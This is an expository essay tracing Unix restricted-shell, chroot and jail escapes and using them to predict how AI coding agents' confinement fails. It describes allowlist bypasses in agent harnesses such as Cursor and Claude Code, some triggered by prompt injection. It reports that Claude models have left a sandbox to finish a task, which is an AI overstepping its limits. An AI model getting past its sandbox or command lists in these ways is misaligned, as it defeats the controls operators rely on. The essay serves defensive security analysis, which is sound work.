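# What decades of Unix jail and restricted shell escapes predict for confining AI agents

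## What it means to confine a program, and what an agent with a shell is

In computer security, confinement means limiting what a running program can read, change or contact. An escape happens when a confined program reaches something the confinement should have blocked. Unix, a family of operating systems that began at Bell Laboratories around 1969 and now includes Linux and macOS, has gained several ways to confine programs since the 1970s. Restricted shells limit which commands a user can run. The chroot call limits a program's view of the file tree to a single branch. System-call filters restrict the requests a program can make to the kernel, and containers apply several such limits to a group of programs. People have escaped from all of these, and decades of papers, advisories and fixes document how.

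AI agents are a new kind of program that now runs inside the same limits. An agent is a language model that issues commands in a loop and reads their results, and many agents run those commands on an ordinary Unix machine. Some have left their confinement or tested it. Escapes with the same underlying cause form an escape class. The question is which classes known from Unix recur with agents, and which failures are new because the confined program can reason.

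### How Unix decides whether a program may open a file

Suppose Ana and Ben have accounts on the same Unix machine, and Ana runs a program that counts the words in her thesis. The running program is a process. It has its own memory and a number that identifies the user account it runs for, here Ana's. It cannot access the disk directly, because only the kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the hardware, the files and the other processes. A process gets anything outside its own memory by making a request to the kernel, called a system call. To read the thesis, the word counter makes the system call named "open" and passes it the file's name.

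That name is a path, a route through directories, such as /home/ana/thesis. In *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (1974), Unix's creators, Ritchie and Thompson, explain that a leading slash makes the kernel start at the top of the file tree and follow the route one directory at a time. At the end of the route, the kernel checks the file's permissions. Ritchie gives the order of the test in *On the Security of UNIX* (1977). The kernel applies the owner's permissions if the process's user number matches the file owner's, the group's permissions if only the group matches, and everybody else's permissions otherwise. Each set has separate entries for reading, writing and executing. If the permissions allow the request, the kernel returns a small number, the file descriptor, which the program uses for all later reads. If Ben's program asks for the same file and Ana has closed it to others, the call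 returns an error.

A path is only a name for a file, though. Ritchie and Thompson point out that a file exists independently of any directory entry and that several equally valid entries may lead to it, so a rule that restricts a path may not restrict the file itself. The kernel also checks permissions when a file is opened, not at each read. Both facts come up again in the history of escapes.

Root, the administrator account (Ritchie and Thompson's "super-user"), is exempt from most permission checks. Ritchie called the mere notion of it "a theoretical, and usually practical, blemish on any protection scheme". Many Unix escapes work by gaining root's authority, or by getting a program that already has that authority to use it for someone who should not have it.

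Ana started her word counter from a shell, the program that reads a typed line, finds the program it names, starts that program as a new process and waits for it to finish. The shell has no special authority. It and everything it starts run under Ana's number, so she can use it to run any program on the machine that her permissions allow, including programs she has just written. Ritchie and Thompson already describe how to withhold the shell from a user by naming some other program in the account's password file entry, to run at login instead. Secretaries got a text editor, and people who logged in to play chess got only chess. It soon "proved desirable to allow a temporary escape from the editor" so that the secretaries could run the formatting program.

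The permission test depends on which user a process belongs to, regardless of which program it is running. A game that Ana copies from a stranger can therefore read her thesis as easily as the word counter can. Confinement puts a second, tighter limit on one particular process, and in Unix that limit was always a later addition. Ritchie wrote that Unix was not developed with security in mind "in any realistic sense".

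### What a sound check requires

The standard for judging such additions is the reference monitor, which is older than most of them. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed it after a panel working for the US Air Force studied computers that people with different security clearances would share. A reference monitor checks every reference by any program to any other program, file or device against a list of what the program's user may do.

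The panel set three requirements for the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, since a program that could alter it could disable its checks. The system must always invoke it, because any code that runs without being checked becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they have no good reason to believe it works.

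Anderson applied these to a computer of the time, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that memory check switched off, so the system did not always invoke the monitor. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it repeatedly.

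The same reply and the same objection apply to the Unix kernel. Every "open" passes through it, but it also manages disks, networks and memory, and the modern Linux kernel has grown to tens of millions of lines. Anderson held that a system not designed for security from the start was unlikely to become secure through later additions. Restricted shells, chroot, system-call filters and containers are all later additions, so on this view we should expect escapes from them, although his argument doesn't let us predict where the gaps will be.

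*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, including least privilege and complete mediation. Least privilege means that every program and user operates with the smallest set of privileges the job needs, which limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. If the system saves the result of a check to gain speed, it must update that result whenever the relevant permissions change. Checking some routes to a resource but missing others is incomplete mediation, which is probably the most common fault in the record of Unix jail and restricted shell escapes.

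Several of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles also apply to confinement. They advise listing what a program may do rather than what it may not, because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something, and somebody complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow something, which nobody notices in normal use. They want users to share as little machinery as possible, since each shared part is a possible path between them. They are sceptical of rating a barrier by the effort needed to get past it, as safes are rated. It is easy to count the possible four-letter passwords (456,976), but the way past most computer protections is to find a mistake in the implementation, and it is very hard to estimate reliably how long that will take. They offer all these principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

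### Lampson's confinement problem

The term "confinement" comes from a narrower problem. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service program written by someone else. Even if the access checks are perfect and the program can touch only what the customer hands over, it can still leak that data to the program's owner. The customer would notice wrong results but will generally see no sign of a leak.

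Lampson sorted the leaks by type of channel. Storage channels are places the service can write to and an unconfined program can read, such as a permanent file in the owner's directory, a temporary file or a message to another process. Legitimate channels are outputs the service needs to do its job. Lampson's example is the bill. The owner must receive a copy, and the service can encode a little of the customer's data in the amounts. Covert channels are effects that nobody designed to carry information. A service that alternates between heavy and light computing changes the speed of the whole machine, and another program can read the changes as a slow, noisy signal.

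Lampson's rule lets a confined program call another program only if that program is trusted or also confined. Banning all calls to other programs would stop every leak, but Lampson rejected this as impractical because it rules out even requests to the operating system. The operating system must therefore be trusted, and its builders have to find and block every channel it offers for leaks. A program can also leak information through the customer's bill and the load it puts on the machine. For these channels, Lampson proposed letting the customer fix in advance what goes into them, or accepting a leak of limited size.

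For agents, confinement means limiting what a program can change and contact as well as what it can leak, but the trade-off is the same. A program cut off from everything is safe but useless. Each connection that makes it useful is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, including a network address that an operator has approved for an agent. Lampson also observed that confinement is a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, not a property of the program, which is why mechanisms built for mail servers can also confine a language model's commands.

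### The agent loop

An agent with shell access has two parts, a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is ordinary software that runs the agent, carries out its commands and applies the operator's rules. The AI company Anthropic makes this distinction in its coding agent's documentation: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a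 message with no tool call, and a single user request can take hundreds of tool calls. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) stresses that the model only proposes commands. In the hosted service it describes, OpenAI's software passes the proposed command to a container, where it runs, and streams the output back to the model.

The model itself therefore usually runs on a provider's servers, away from the files in question. The kernel handles a process that the harness started, which has a user number and makes system calls. If that process tries to open Ana's thesis, the kernel runs the same test as it did for the word counter, and nothing in the request records whether a person, a script or a model chose it. The old mechanisms therefore apply unchanged, with the same weaknesses.

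The harness adds a layer of checks above the kernel's. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build these systems, finds much the same checks across products: command isolation, human approval before risky steps, written permission rules, and caps on steps and cost. The 1972 requirements apply to this layer too. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, its confined environment for commands, covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. This is a documented design choice, but it means that some requests never go through the sandbox's checks.

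Codex also describes the sandbox in the prompt, including which folders are writable, what network access there is and when to ask the user for permission. Unlike a confined mail server, a model can use this description to avoid commands that will fail and to work out what the sandbox still allows.

### Code execution by design

An intruder who attacks a web server in a container must first find a flaw in the server that lets them run their own code. The container's confinement is tested only after that, and many containers are never tested this way. An agent can run its own code from the start. Its operator gives it a shell, usually a programming language or two, and permission to run whatever it writes, because its job is to write and run programs.

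The second volume of the Air Force study depends on the same distinction. Anderson wrote that an external attacker must first gain access to the system, which a malicious user already has, and that a user who can write programs freely has nearly all the tools needed for a penetration. The panel considered restricting users to a query language instead of letting them program. That reduces the threat without removing it, since a user can still feed the system malformed or unexpected input, and it would defeat the purpose of a coding agent.

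The chance of an escape from an ordinary confined service is roughly the chance that somebody gets code running inside it, times the chance that they try to get out, times the chance that they succeed. For an agent with a shell, the first factor is one, because it can already run code. The attack surface, meaning all the code and services that a confined program can reach and might exploit, is exposed from the first command. The second factor is generally lower for an agent, because an intruder who has broken into a container usually wants to leave it, while an agent fixing a spreadsheet usually has no reason to. The risk therefore depends a good deal on where an attempt might come from.

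Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) separates three sources of risk. The first is the user, who may be hostile, or may carelessly approve a destructive command without understanding it or ask the agent to get around an annoying check. The second is an outsider, who may attack the harness by conventional means or use prompt injection, which means placing instructions where the agent will read and follow them, such as in a project's README file. The third is the model, which may take a harmful step that nobody requested while pursuing its task. Anthropic reports that Claude models have left a sandbox to finish a task, and that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions "nobody thought to write down".

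People who secure Unix systems have long dealt with hostile users and with outsiders who feed crafted input to a program that has more authority than they do. Their experience offers much less guidance on the risks that come from a model's own pursuit of its task. A word-counting program that hits a permission error prints a message and stops, but an agent reads the error and may try another way to reach the same file.

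The three also call for partly different remedies. Training and filters can make a model less likely to follow planted instructions or to overreach, but Anthropic says these shape only what an agent tends to do. A limit in the environment works whatever the cause. If a password never enters the sandbox, no user, outsider or model can send it out from there. Anderson's panel referred only to a "malicious user" for a similar reason. The defence had to hold against both a foreign agent and a disgruntled employee, whatever their motives.

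### How an old escape becomes a prediction

The cause of most Unix escapes can be described in general terms, so it can also be used to predict how agents will escape. If incomplete mediation, for example, is as common around agents as it was around Unix programs, agents should escape mainly by routes that the check never covered, and only rarely by defeating the check itself. Published agent cases can support or contradict this prediction. If an agent escaped by a route with no Unix counterpart, that would be evidence against using the Unix record as a guide, and the agent's ability to reason might explain the escape.

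Such comparisons are biased because the public cases are the ones that somebody noticed and chose to publish, so the record is better evidence of how confinement fails than of how often it does. Anderson made a related point about "tiger teams", the groups that tested systems by trying to break in. The panel knew of no team that had failed to break in, but even a failure would have shown only that the system's security was unknown. Likewise, the security of an agent's confinement is still unknown if nobody has seen the agent escape.

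## Restricted shells, and lists of permitted commands

A restricted shell is a Unix shell with some features switched off. It runs only commands from a set that an administrator has chosen. Many agent harnesses similarly compare each command the model proposes with a list of permitted ones, so the restricted shell is the closest Unix precedent for that check.

### From rsh to rbash

The restricted shell dates from 1977 at the latest. In May of that year, *PWB/UNIX User's Manual* (Dolotta, Haight and Piskorik, 1977) documented a command named rsh in the Programmer's Workbench, an edition of Unix that Bell Laboratories made for large programming projects. Under rsh, the user could not change directory, alter the search path (the list of directories where the shell looks for commands), put a slash in a command's name, switch the shell's input to another file, or use the two symbols that send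 a command's output into a file. According to the manual, these five restrictions together lock the user into the login directory, limit the available commands to those in chosen directories, and "eliminate the direct creation or modification of files". They prevent only direct changes, because a permitted program could still write files itself.

The Seventh Edition of Unix, from 1979, also had a restricted mode, which *Restricted Shells*, part of an O'Reilly pocket reference, describes as undocumented. Harris (1983), in *Does 4.1BSD have a restricted shell?*, found it by reading the source code. It enforced the usual bans except the one on changing the search path. Harris thought administrators were supposed to lock the path themselves. By May 1980, the manual page for System III, a later release, listed four bans. That page, reproduced as Typewritten Software's *rsh(1)* (1980), also says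 that administrators often set up a directory of commands that can be "safely invoked", and that some systems supply a restricted editor, red. According to Harris, red refused to run Unix commands or open any file with a slash in its name.

Bash, the usual shell on Linux, has a restricted mode named rbash. Debian's *The Restricted Shell*, a section of the Bash 5.3 manual, lists fifteen prohibitions. It doesn't give a reason for each one, but the reasons follow from what the prohibited features do.

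| What rbash forbids | What the feature would otherwise allow |
|---|---|
| Changing directory | Moving to other parts of the file tree |
| Changing five settings, including the search path and the name of the user's shell | Choosing where the shell finds commands, which shell other programs start, and which files a new shell reads |
| Slashes in command names | Running a program from any directory by giving its path |
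| Running a file of commands inside the current shell, if the file's name has a slash or the user picks the search path (two bans) | Bringing in instructions from elsewhere on the machine |
| Slashes in file names given to the history command | Reading and writing files through the record of past commands |
| Slashes in file names given to the command that records where programs are | Attaching a permitted name to a different program |
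| Taking functions or shell options from the surrounding environment at startup (two bans) | Changing what a permitted command means before the session begins |
| Six symbols that redirect output | Creating or overwriting files without any other program |
| Replacing the shell with another command | Leaving the restricted shell |
| Loading or deleting built-in commands, and re-enabling disabled ones (two bans) | Adding code to the shell, or restoring what the administrator took away |
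| Looking for a command in the system's default directories | Finding programs outside the chosen directories |
| Turning restricted mode off | Ending the restrictions |

Most of the later bans protect the earlier ones. For example, a ban on slashes in command names does little good if the user can attach a permitted name to some other program. The development version of *The Restricted Shell* adds a warning about symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, because a user could use them to get around the ban on writing. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that lists of prohibitions have gaps that surface late, as this one did.

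rbash also makes a deliberate exception for permitted commands that are scripts, which it runs in a shell with no restrictions, as rsh did in 1977. This lets an administrator offer the user a menu of scripts that use the shell's full power. According to the 1980 manual page, this scheme assumes that the user does not have both write and execute permission in the same directory. A user who has both can write a script and run it without restrictions.

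### Programs that start other programs

The main way to escape a restricted shell is to start a forbidden program from a permitted one, which breaks none of the shell's rules. The shell controls which programs the user starts from its prompt. A running program can start another through a system call, and the kernel checks that call against the user's permissions, not the shell's list.

Editors, mail readers and pagers (programs that show a long text one screen at a time) often let the user run a command without leaving the program, a feature known as a shell escape. The secretaries at Bell Laboratories who got an editor in place of a shell soon had a shell escape. The *Manual of the PWB (aka Mashey) Shell* (1977) documents an option that makes the shell run a single line and exit, and recommends it for interactive programs "which allow users to execute system commands". Shell escapes work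 as their designers intended, but in a restricted account they make mediation incomplete, because the restricted shell checks the commands typed at its own prompt but not those run through the editor.

Other programs have similar powers that are less obvious from their names. The manual by Dolotta and colleagues that introduced rsh describes several. A text-substitution tool can run a Unix command while it processes text. Make, which builds programs, passes lines from a project file to a shell. Sed, which edits a stream of text, can write some of that text to a file, even though rsh forbade the user to send output to one. Security researchers now keep public catalogues of common Unix programs that can start a shell or read and write files, so an administrator can look up many of these features. Each such program has a legitimate use, and removing the feature would usually break something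 people depend on.

The Bash manual advises administrators to permit only a few verified commands, warns that those with shell escapes are "particularly vulnerable", and recommends jails, zones or containers as more secure. Ramey (2025), who maintains Bash, likewise treats choosing the permitted programs as part of the administrator's job. This division of labour is fair, but it means that how well the shell's fifteen bans work depends on how well the administrator knows every permitted program.

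### A list of five commands, worked on paper

In August 1988, an administrator who signed himself Bob ran a public-access Unix system in Murfreesboro, Tennessee. He gave his restricted users a directory with just a few commands, and he named five: who, cat, readnews, vnews and vi. We can add these to an empty account one at a time and see what the user can do at each step.

The who command prints the names of the people logged in and does little else. Cat prints the contents of a file. The restricted shell bans slashes in the names of commands but not in their arguments, so cat can print any file the account has permission to read. Readnews displays articles from Usenet, the network of discussion groups that preceded web forums. It can also save an article to a file, which lets the user create files even though the ban on redirecting output was meant to prevent that.

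Vnews shows the same articles on a full screen, and it also lets the user run shell commands. The new shell is an ordinary one, so the user can change directory, redirect output and run any program the account's permissions allow. Vi, a text editor, has the same feature and so gives the user no further access. A list that seems to permit five modest tasks therefore in effect permits use of the whole account. Bob had noticed that his users could do "anything their heart desires", but he added that they were still within normal system security. The list no longer restricted them, but the kernel's file permissions still applied to every program that vnews or vi started.

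In general, a user can do whatever the listed programs allow, plus whatever becomes possible through the programs they can start and the files they can write. If one listed program can start any other, the user has the full permissions of the account, however harmless the rest of the list is. Longer lists are therefore much riskier. Suppose an administrator reviews each program separately and overlooks such a feature one time in twenty (an invented figure). With five programs, the chance of at least one oversight is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. With fifty programs, it is about 92 percent.

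Bob knew about the restricted editor but hated to limit his users to it. A few months later, De Bra (1988) wrote in *Restricted shell* that it is very difficult to find a useful set of commands that doesn't let the user break out. A coding agent needs many more commands than a newsreader's user does, including the tools that build and run programs.

### What administrators knew by 1984

Administrators already worried about shell escapes when Bob wrote. Kramer (1983), in *Does 4.1BSD have a restricted shell?*, called programs that have them "the one thing you have to be concerned about". The fullest discussion began on Usenet in July 1984, when Zimmermann asked, in *Is the restricted shell really secure?* (1984), whether the restricted shell was secure against Unix experts logging in over the network or could only control beginners.

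McFerrin (1984), in the same thread, answered that a restricted shell could be secure if administrators followed certain guidelines. They should put only the permitted commands in a separate directory and keep the user from modifying it. They should also wrap standard programs in small scripts that check the arguments, so that cat, for example, refuses a path leading out of the user's area. Spencer (1984) was sceptical and reported Ritchie as saying, roughly, that nobody could build a secure restricted shell by taking things out of the regular one: "Every one of those I've seen, I've broken." The remark is second-hand and gives no details of the breaks, but few people knew Unix better than Ritchie.

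*Restricted shells (or how to keep awake at night)* (Freeman, 1984) describes a restricted shell that the University of Toronto made for first-year students by cutting pieces out of the standard one. The early versions were about as safe as "posting the superuser password on every wall in the city". Students found holes, the staff fixed them, and after about a year the shell was fairly secure. Then the university let students run programs in their own directories. Students discovered that the copy program could give them files that they could both write and execute, which broke the assumption in the 1980 manual page, and their scripts ran without restrictions. The staff fixed this by changing the copy program.

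Freeman also reported no security problems for well over 18 months, which seems to support McFerrin. But by then the restricted shell had become much more like the regular one, and the students were writing their programs in Turing, a language that gave them no access to Unix system calls. Freeman himself advised running the real shell with good passwords, because he thought elementary precautions gave better security than "the illusion of a restricted shell".

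McFerrin was probably right in principle. A list of permitted programs confines the user if every program on it is safe with every argument it accepts, but meeting that condition takes a lot of work. Dalva (1984) pointed out that removing the shell's change-directory command achieves little if the user can run a program that makes the same system call. Murray, in *"Special" shells a security hole?* (1987), wanted a restricted vi but thought it silly to write a restricted version of every program on the system. Restricting even one program could be a large job. A Usenet post from 1990, *How to prevent VI from getting a shell?*, listed the features of vi that an administrator would have to disable and concluded that closing all the loopholes meant breaking the editor "exceptionally comprehensively".

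### Command lists in coding agents

Approving every command is slow, so many harnesses let the user allowlist commands that run without a prompt. Some also have a denylist of commands to block. A denylist is usually weaker, for Dalva's reason. An agent that can write and run a program can get the effect of a blocked command without using its name.

These lists have the old problem that some permitted programs do more than their names suggest. A harness also commonly checks a command line as text before handing it to a shell, which may then rewrite the line by expanding shorthand or running one command to produce the arguments for another. If the harness predicts these changes incorrectly, what is carried out differs from what was checked, a difference called a check-use gap. Rbash avoids this problem because it applies its bans inside the shell, as the shell interprets the line.

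Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had two published flaws of this kind in 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, says the first was published on 1 August. Until Cursor's developers fixed it in version 1.3, a command outside the allowlist could run without approval if it sat inside a line that the check accepted, because the shell ran the inner command too. An attacker could trigger the flaw through prompt injection. NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, says Cursor asked about every terminal command by default, so the flaw affected users who had switched to an allowlist.

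The check soon failed again. On 26 November 2025, *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), from the AI security company HiddenLayer, reported a flaw in Cursor versions from 1.3.4 up to, but not including, 2.0. This time the unlisted command was written in a shorthand that two common shells expand and that Cursor's check misread. HiddenLayer rated the severity at 9.8 out of 10. The versions released after the first repair had the same weakness in a different notation, much as the Toronto shell did after each of its repairs.

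A flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code is closer to Bob's problem. The harness had a default list of commands that it treated as safe. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), the list was too broad, so an agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without the user's confirmation. The advisory attributes this to the list and mentions no error in reading the command line. The flaw affected versions before 1.0.4, according to Checkmarx's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an OS Command*. Anthropic released the fix by automatic update, and GitLab published its advisory on 18 August 2025.

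Claude Code also had several errors in how it read commands. OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists one from August involving a command for printing text (*GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34*, 2025) and one from September involving a search command (*GHSA-qxfv-fcpc-w36x*, 2025). The harness tried to allow sed only for reading, but OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025) reports a parsing error, from November, that let sed write to any file on the host. Forty-eight years earlier, the manual that introduced rsh had documented that sed could write files. On 3 December, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) described further parsing errors that defeated the read-only check and let an attacker run any code. Anthropic had fixed those in version 1.0.93, according to Checkmarx's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command*.

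That makes five advisories for one product in about four months. The count doesn't show that Claude Code was worse than its competitors, because it depends on how hard outside researchers looked and on what the company chose to publish. The advisories also don't describe agents that escaped on their own initiative. According to the GitLab entries, reliable exploitation requires an attacker to get untrusted text into the model's context. But models often put several commands on one line for ordinary reasons, so an agent could probably get through a gap like this by accident.

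Better parsing would keep a harness from misreading commands, but it wouldn't solve the older problem that a permitted command can run other code. The effects of make, or of a command that runs a project's tests, depend on project files, and editing those files is part of a coding agent's job. To know what these commands will do, the harness would have to examine the code they run as well as the command line.

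### What the lists are still good for

Administrators did use restricted shells to control beginners, which was Zimmermann's second possibility. *Restricted Mail Summary*, a 1993 survey of administrators, includes San Diego State University, where many staff read mail from home and did not know Unix. The university gave them a menu with mail, news and two lookup services. It removed the ability to save files or start a shell from the mail program, and disabled shell escapes in the editor. This was a sensible arrangement for people who wanted to read their mail and had no interest in getting out.

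A similar argument applies to agents' command lists. An agent is usually trying to do what its user asked, and a harness that stops before deleting a directory will catch many simple mistakes. An allowlist also removes prompts for commands such as listing a folder, so the user can read the remaining prompts more carefully. The list doesn't have to withstand an attacker to provide these benefits. However, it works less well for an agent than for the staff in San Diego, because the model has probably read the manuals for all the permitted programs and may try another command when the first one fails.

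In January 1989, Nerenberg suggested a stricter alternative in *Restricted shell*, which was to write a program that offers only the functions the job needs, so that the user never has a shell. The equivalent for an agent is a small set of narrow tools, such as one that looks up an order or files a bug report. This suits an agent with a fixed task but is much harder for a coding agent, because a tool that runs code the agent has written is about as powerful as a shell.

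### The prediction for agents

If the Unix record is a good guide, an agent held only by a list of permitted commands will get out through a command on the list, usually by using a documented feature or a command line that the harness parsed incorrectly. It should rarely need a kernel vulnerability that the kernel's developers don't know about. Developers will repair these lists one command at a time, and new gaps will keep appearing as long as the lists include general-purpose programs. The damage should depend mostly on what other limits are in place. Bob's users got the whole account and no more, and an agent that gets past its list should likewise get whatever files and network addresses its environment leaves open. If an agent with general-purpose tools tried persistently to get past a command list and failed, with no other limit in place, that would be evidence against this prediction.

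## chroot, and limits based on file paths

A command list controls which programs a user can start, while chroot controls which files any program run under it can name. The file tools of many AI agents try to restrict files in the same way by checking paths. Both chroot and these tools fail when a path leads somewhere the restriction did not account for.

### What the call changes

The kernel keeps a root directory for each process and starts there when it looks up a path that begins with a slash. The root directory is usually the top of the file tree. Other paths start at the working directory, the folder the process is currently in. In the Seventh Edition manual, reproduced as man.bsd.lv's *CHDIR(2)*, the chdir call changes the working directory and chroot changes the root directory. Only the super-user may call chroot.

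Suppose an administrator sets a file server's root to /srv/public. When the server tries to open /etc/passwd, the list of accounts, the kernel looks for /srv/public/etc/passwd. The server gets whatever file the administrator put there, or an error if there is none. Any program the server starts inherits the same root, so the administrator also has to copy in the libraries and other files those programs need.

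The process is otherwise unchanged after chroot. It keeps its user ID and the privileges that go with it. It can still open network connections and signal other processes running under the same ID, and its open files stay open. *What chroot() is really for* (Edge, 2007) points out that the call doesn't change the working directory either, so a process's working directory can still be outside its new root.

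*Chroot Origins* compares the code of early Unix releases and finds chroot, as system call 61, in the Seventh Edition, which Bell Laboratories released in 1979, but not in the Sixth. Histories of Unix often credit chroot instead to Bill Joy, who worked on Berkeley's version of the system, and date it to March 1982. That credit comes from a footnote in *Jails* (Kamp and Watson, 2000), which quotes a private message from McKusick, a Berkeley colleague of Joy's who had access to the old change logs. The 1982 change only moved existing code from one file to another, along with the call for opening files, which is about as old as Unix. McKusick guessed that Joy wanted to build a new release using only the files in that release's own directory, and he remembered no other use from the early days.

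### The repair of 1983

Every Unix directory has an entry named "..", which leads to its parent. In the Seventh Edition, chroot gave a process a new root directory, but ".." in that directory still led to its parent. Harris (1983), in *Security*, gave the example of a process with its root at /usr/guest, which could follow ".." up to /usr. The first version of chroot therefore could not confine a process. Miles (1983), in *chroot()*, had explained a few days earlier that two later versions of Unix, System III and 4.1BSD, already treated the parent of the root as the root itself.

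Harris posted a three-line repair for 4.1BSD. Before the kernel follows a parent entry, it compares the directory it has reached with the process's root, and if they match it stays where it is. The check fails if a process can start from a directory outside the root, because the walk upward never passes through the root and continues to the top of the real file tree.

Two days later, Watt (1983), in *Security*, warned that a separate file system "does NOT give you a separate 'virtual machine'". Guests would still compete with other users for processor time. They would also share the kernel's single set of user numbers, so a guest with the same number as an ordinary user could kill that user's processes. Shared terminals were another security problem. Watt proposed giving the guests their own user numbers, no root account and no entries for disks or tapes, but he thought it simpler to run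 a second copy of Unix in a real virtual machine. Linux eventually separated several of the things he listed with namespaces, which containers use.

### Root's other powers, and handles left open

The repair left two classes of escape that still exist. The first relies on root privileges. Chroot restricts which file paths a process can use, but a process running as root can reach disks, memory and other processes through requests that don't need a path into the forbidden part of the tree. Red Hat gives the example of such a process changing the kernel's record of its root directory. The fix is to remove the process's root privileges before it runs anything untrusted.

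The second class comes from leftover handles. A handle is anything that already refers to a file or directory, such as a file descriptor or the working directory, so the kernel can use it without looking up a path from the root. A file opened before the chroot call therefore remains readable after it. An open directory outside the new root is worse, because a process can start new paths from it, and those paths never reach the root where Harris's check applies. The program that sets up the confinement has to move inside the new root and close every directory it has open elsewhere, because a single leftover directory handle is enough for an escape.

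With both precautions, chroot has some use in security. Edge mentions the name server BIND and the web server Apache, which administrators sometimes run without root privileges in their own branch of the file tree. An intruder who takes over such a server still can't read files outside the branch unless they can become root. A setuid program runs with its owner's privileges, so a flawed one inside the branch would remove that protection. In 2025, sudo, a widely used setuid program, had a flaw in its own chroot option that let ordinary users become root.

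Red Hat is more sceptical, arguing that correct file permissions would confine the intruder just as well and that chroot encourages a false sense of security. That seems too strong, because an ordinary Unix machine has many files that every account can read, and chroot puts them all out of reach at once, including any whose permissions somebody set wrongly. But Red Hat is right that an intruder inside a chroot can still send spam and reach the local network, since neither requires files outside the chroot.

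According to Kamp and Watson, chroot was never meant as a security mechanism, but anonymous FTP, an early public file-download service, came to depend on it. It suited FTP fairly well because visitors could request only a few file operations and could not run their own programs. Cheswick took a bigger risk at Bell Laboratories in 1991, when he used a chroot environment to watch an intruder. An agent with a shell is much more like Cheswick's intruder than like a visitor downloading files.

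### The Linux dispute of 2007

In September 2007, Semler sent the Linux kernel developers a patch to stop processes from escaping a chroot (*sys_chroot+sys_fchdir Fix*, 2007). Eggert replied that keeping a directory open outside the new root was convenient because it let an installer read archives from one tree while unpacking them into another (*Re: sys_chroot+sys_fchdir Fix*, 2007). The argument ran to at least 97 messages.

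Newall argued that chroot was buggy because a process could walk back out of its new root, which conflicted with the call's essential function of changing that root. He thought chroot was mainly meant to aid security, and that people with honest reasons to go in and out had better and safer ways to do it. He also cited the manual of SCO, a Unix vendor, according to which the parent directory entry (`..`) can't be used to reach files outside the new root. Semler added that, as far as he knew, FreeBSD didn't allow such exits, so programs that relied on them wouldn't work everywhere.

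One person in the thread, Marek, had written a tool that entered a chroot to load newer libraries and then returned to the real root, so he asked the developers not to change anything. Van de Ven (2007), in *Re: Chroot bug*, said that chroot's main purpose was to keep separate sets of libraries for testing and for building software. Cox (2007), in the same thread, wrote that chroot "is not and never has been a security tool" and pointed out that its specification explicitly leaves the working directory unchanged. In Cox's view, the call changed the root but didn't guarantee that the process couldn't change it back. Bunk thought the patch would achieve little, because an attacker who became root inside a chroot had other ways out.

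The patch was not adopted. Edge reported that it would have violated POSIX, the shared standard for Unix-like systems, and broken many ordinary uses of the call. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, returned to the subject in 2014, and Linux Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News* quotes him as calling an escape-proof chroot "basically impossible if you allow root". He recommended pivot_root, a different call, for containment, but thought chroot could still be one small part of a larger design.

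Cox and Bunk had the better argument about the patch, which would have blocked one way for root to escape and left others open. But Newall was right about how people used chroot. Administrators relied on it as a boundary though its maintainers did not regard it as one, so they could not expect the maintainers to fix escapes.

### FreeBSD jails

FreeBSD's developers had already chosen to limit root rather than take it away from confined programs, because their customers included web hosting companies that wanted to give each client an administrator account on a shared machine. Kamp and Watson's solution was the jail, which appeared in FreeBSD 4.0 in 2000. Each jail has its own root account, but the kernel limits what that account can do.

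A jail builds on chroot, and Kamp and Watson first fixed the known escapes from it. The kernel now recorded the first new root a process received and stopped the process from moving above it. It also refused a chroot call from a process that still had directories open. Jailed processes could not see or signal processes outside the jail, and each jail could use only one network address. These changes covered several of the things Watt had listed in 1983.

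To limit root, Kamp and Watson went through every check the kernel used to give root special treatment. They counted about 260 and let a jailed root pass only about 35. A jailed root can change the owner of a file in its jail, for example, but it can't load code into the kernel, attach a disk or create a device entry. The kernel refuses by default, so a new driver that uses the kernel's root check will reject a jailed root unless a developer decides otherwise. This design follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to list what a program may do, and it took only about 400 lines of new code.

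Kamp and Watson acknowledged the limits of jails. Jails did not block covert channels, and two jails could communicate over the network in the normal way. One jail could also use enough processor time to slow the others down. Every jail ran on the same kernel, so a mistake in any part of the kernel that a jailed process could reach might let that process escape.

Ilja and Smith audited the kernel code that a jailed root user can reach and found roughly 50 separate problems, including memory errors. Their December 2025 talk, *Escaping Containment*, demonstrated working escapes. A forum discussion of the talk, *From the 39c3*, suggests that the problems persist because many parts of the kernel predate jails and assume that root is unrestricted, and developers never revised all of them. Denying privileges by default protects only code that checks for them, and it doesn't stop a jailed process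 from exploiting a memory error in code it is allowed to use.

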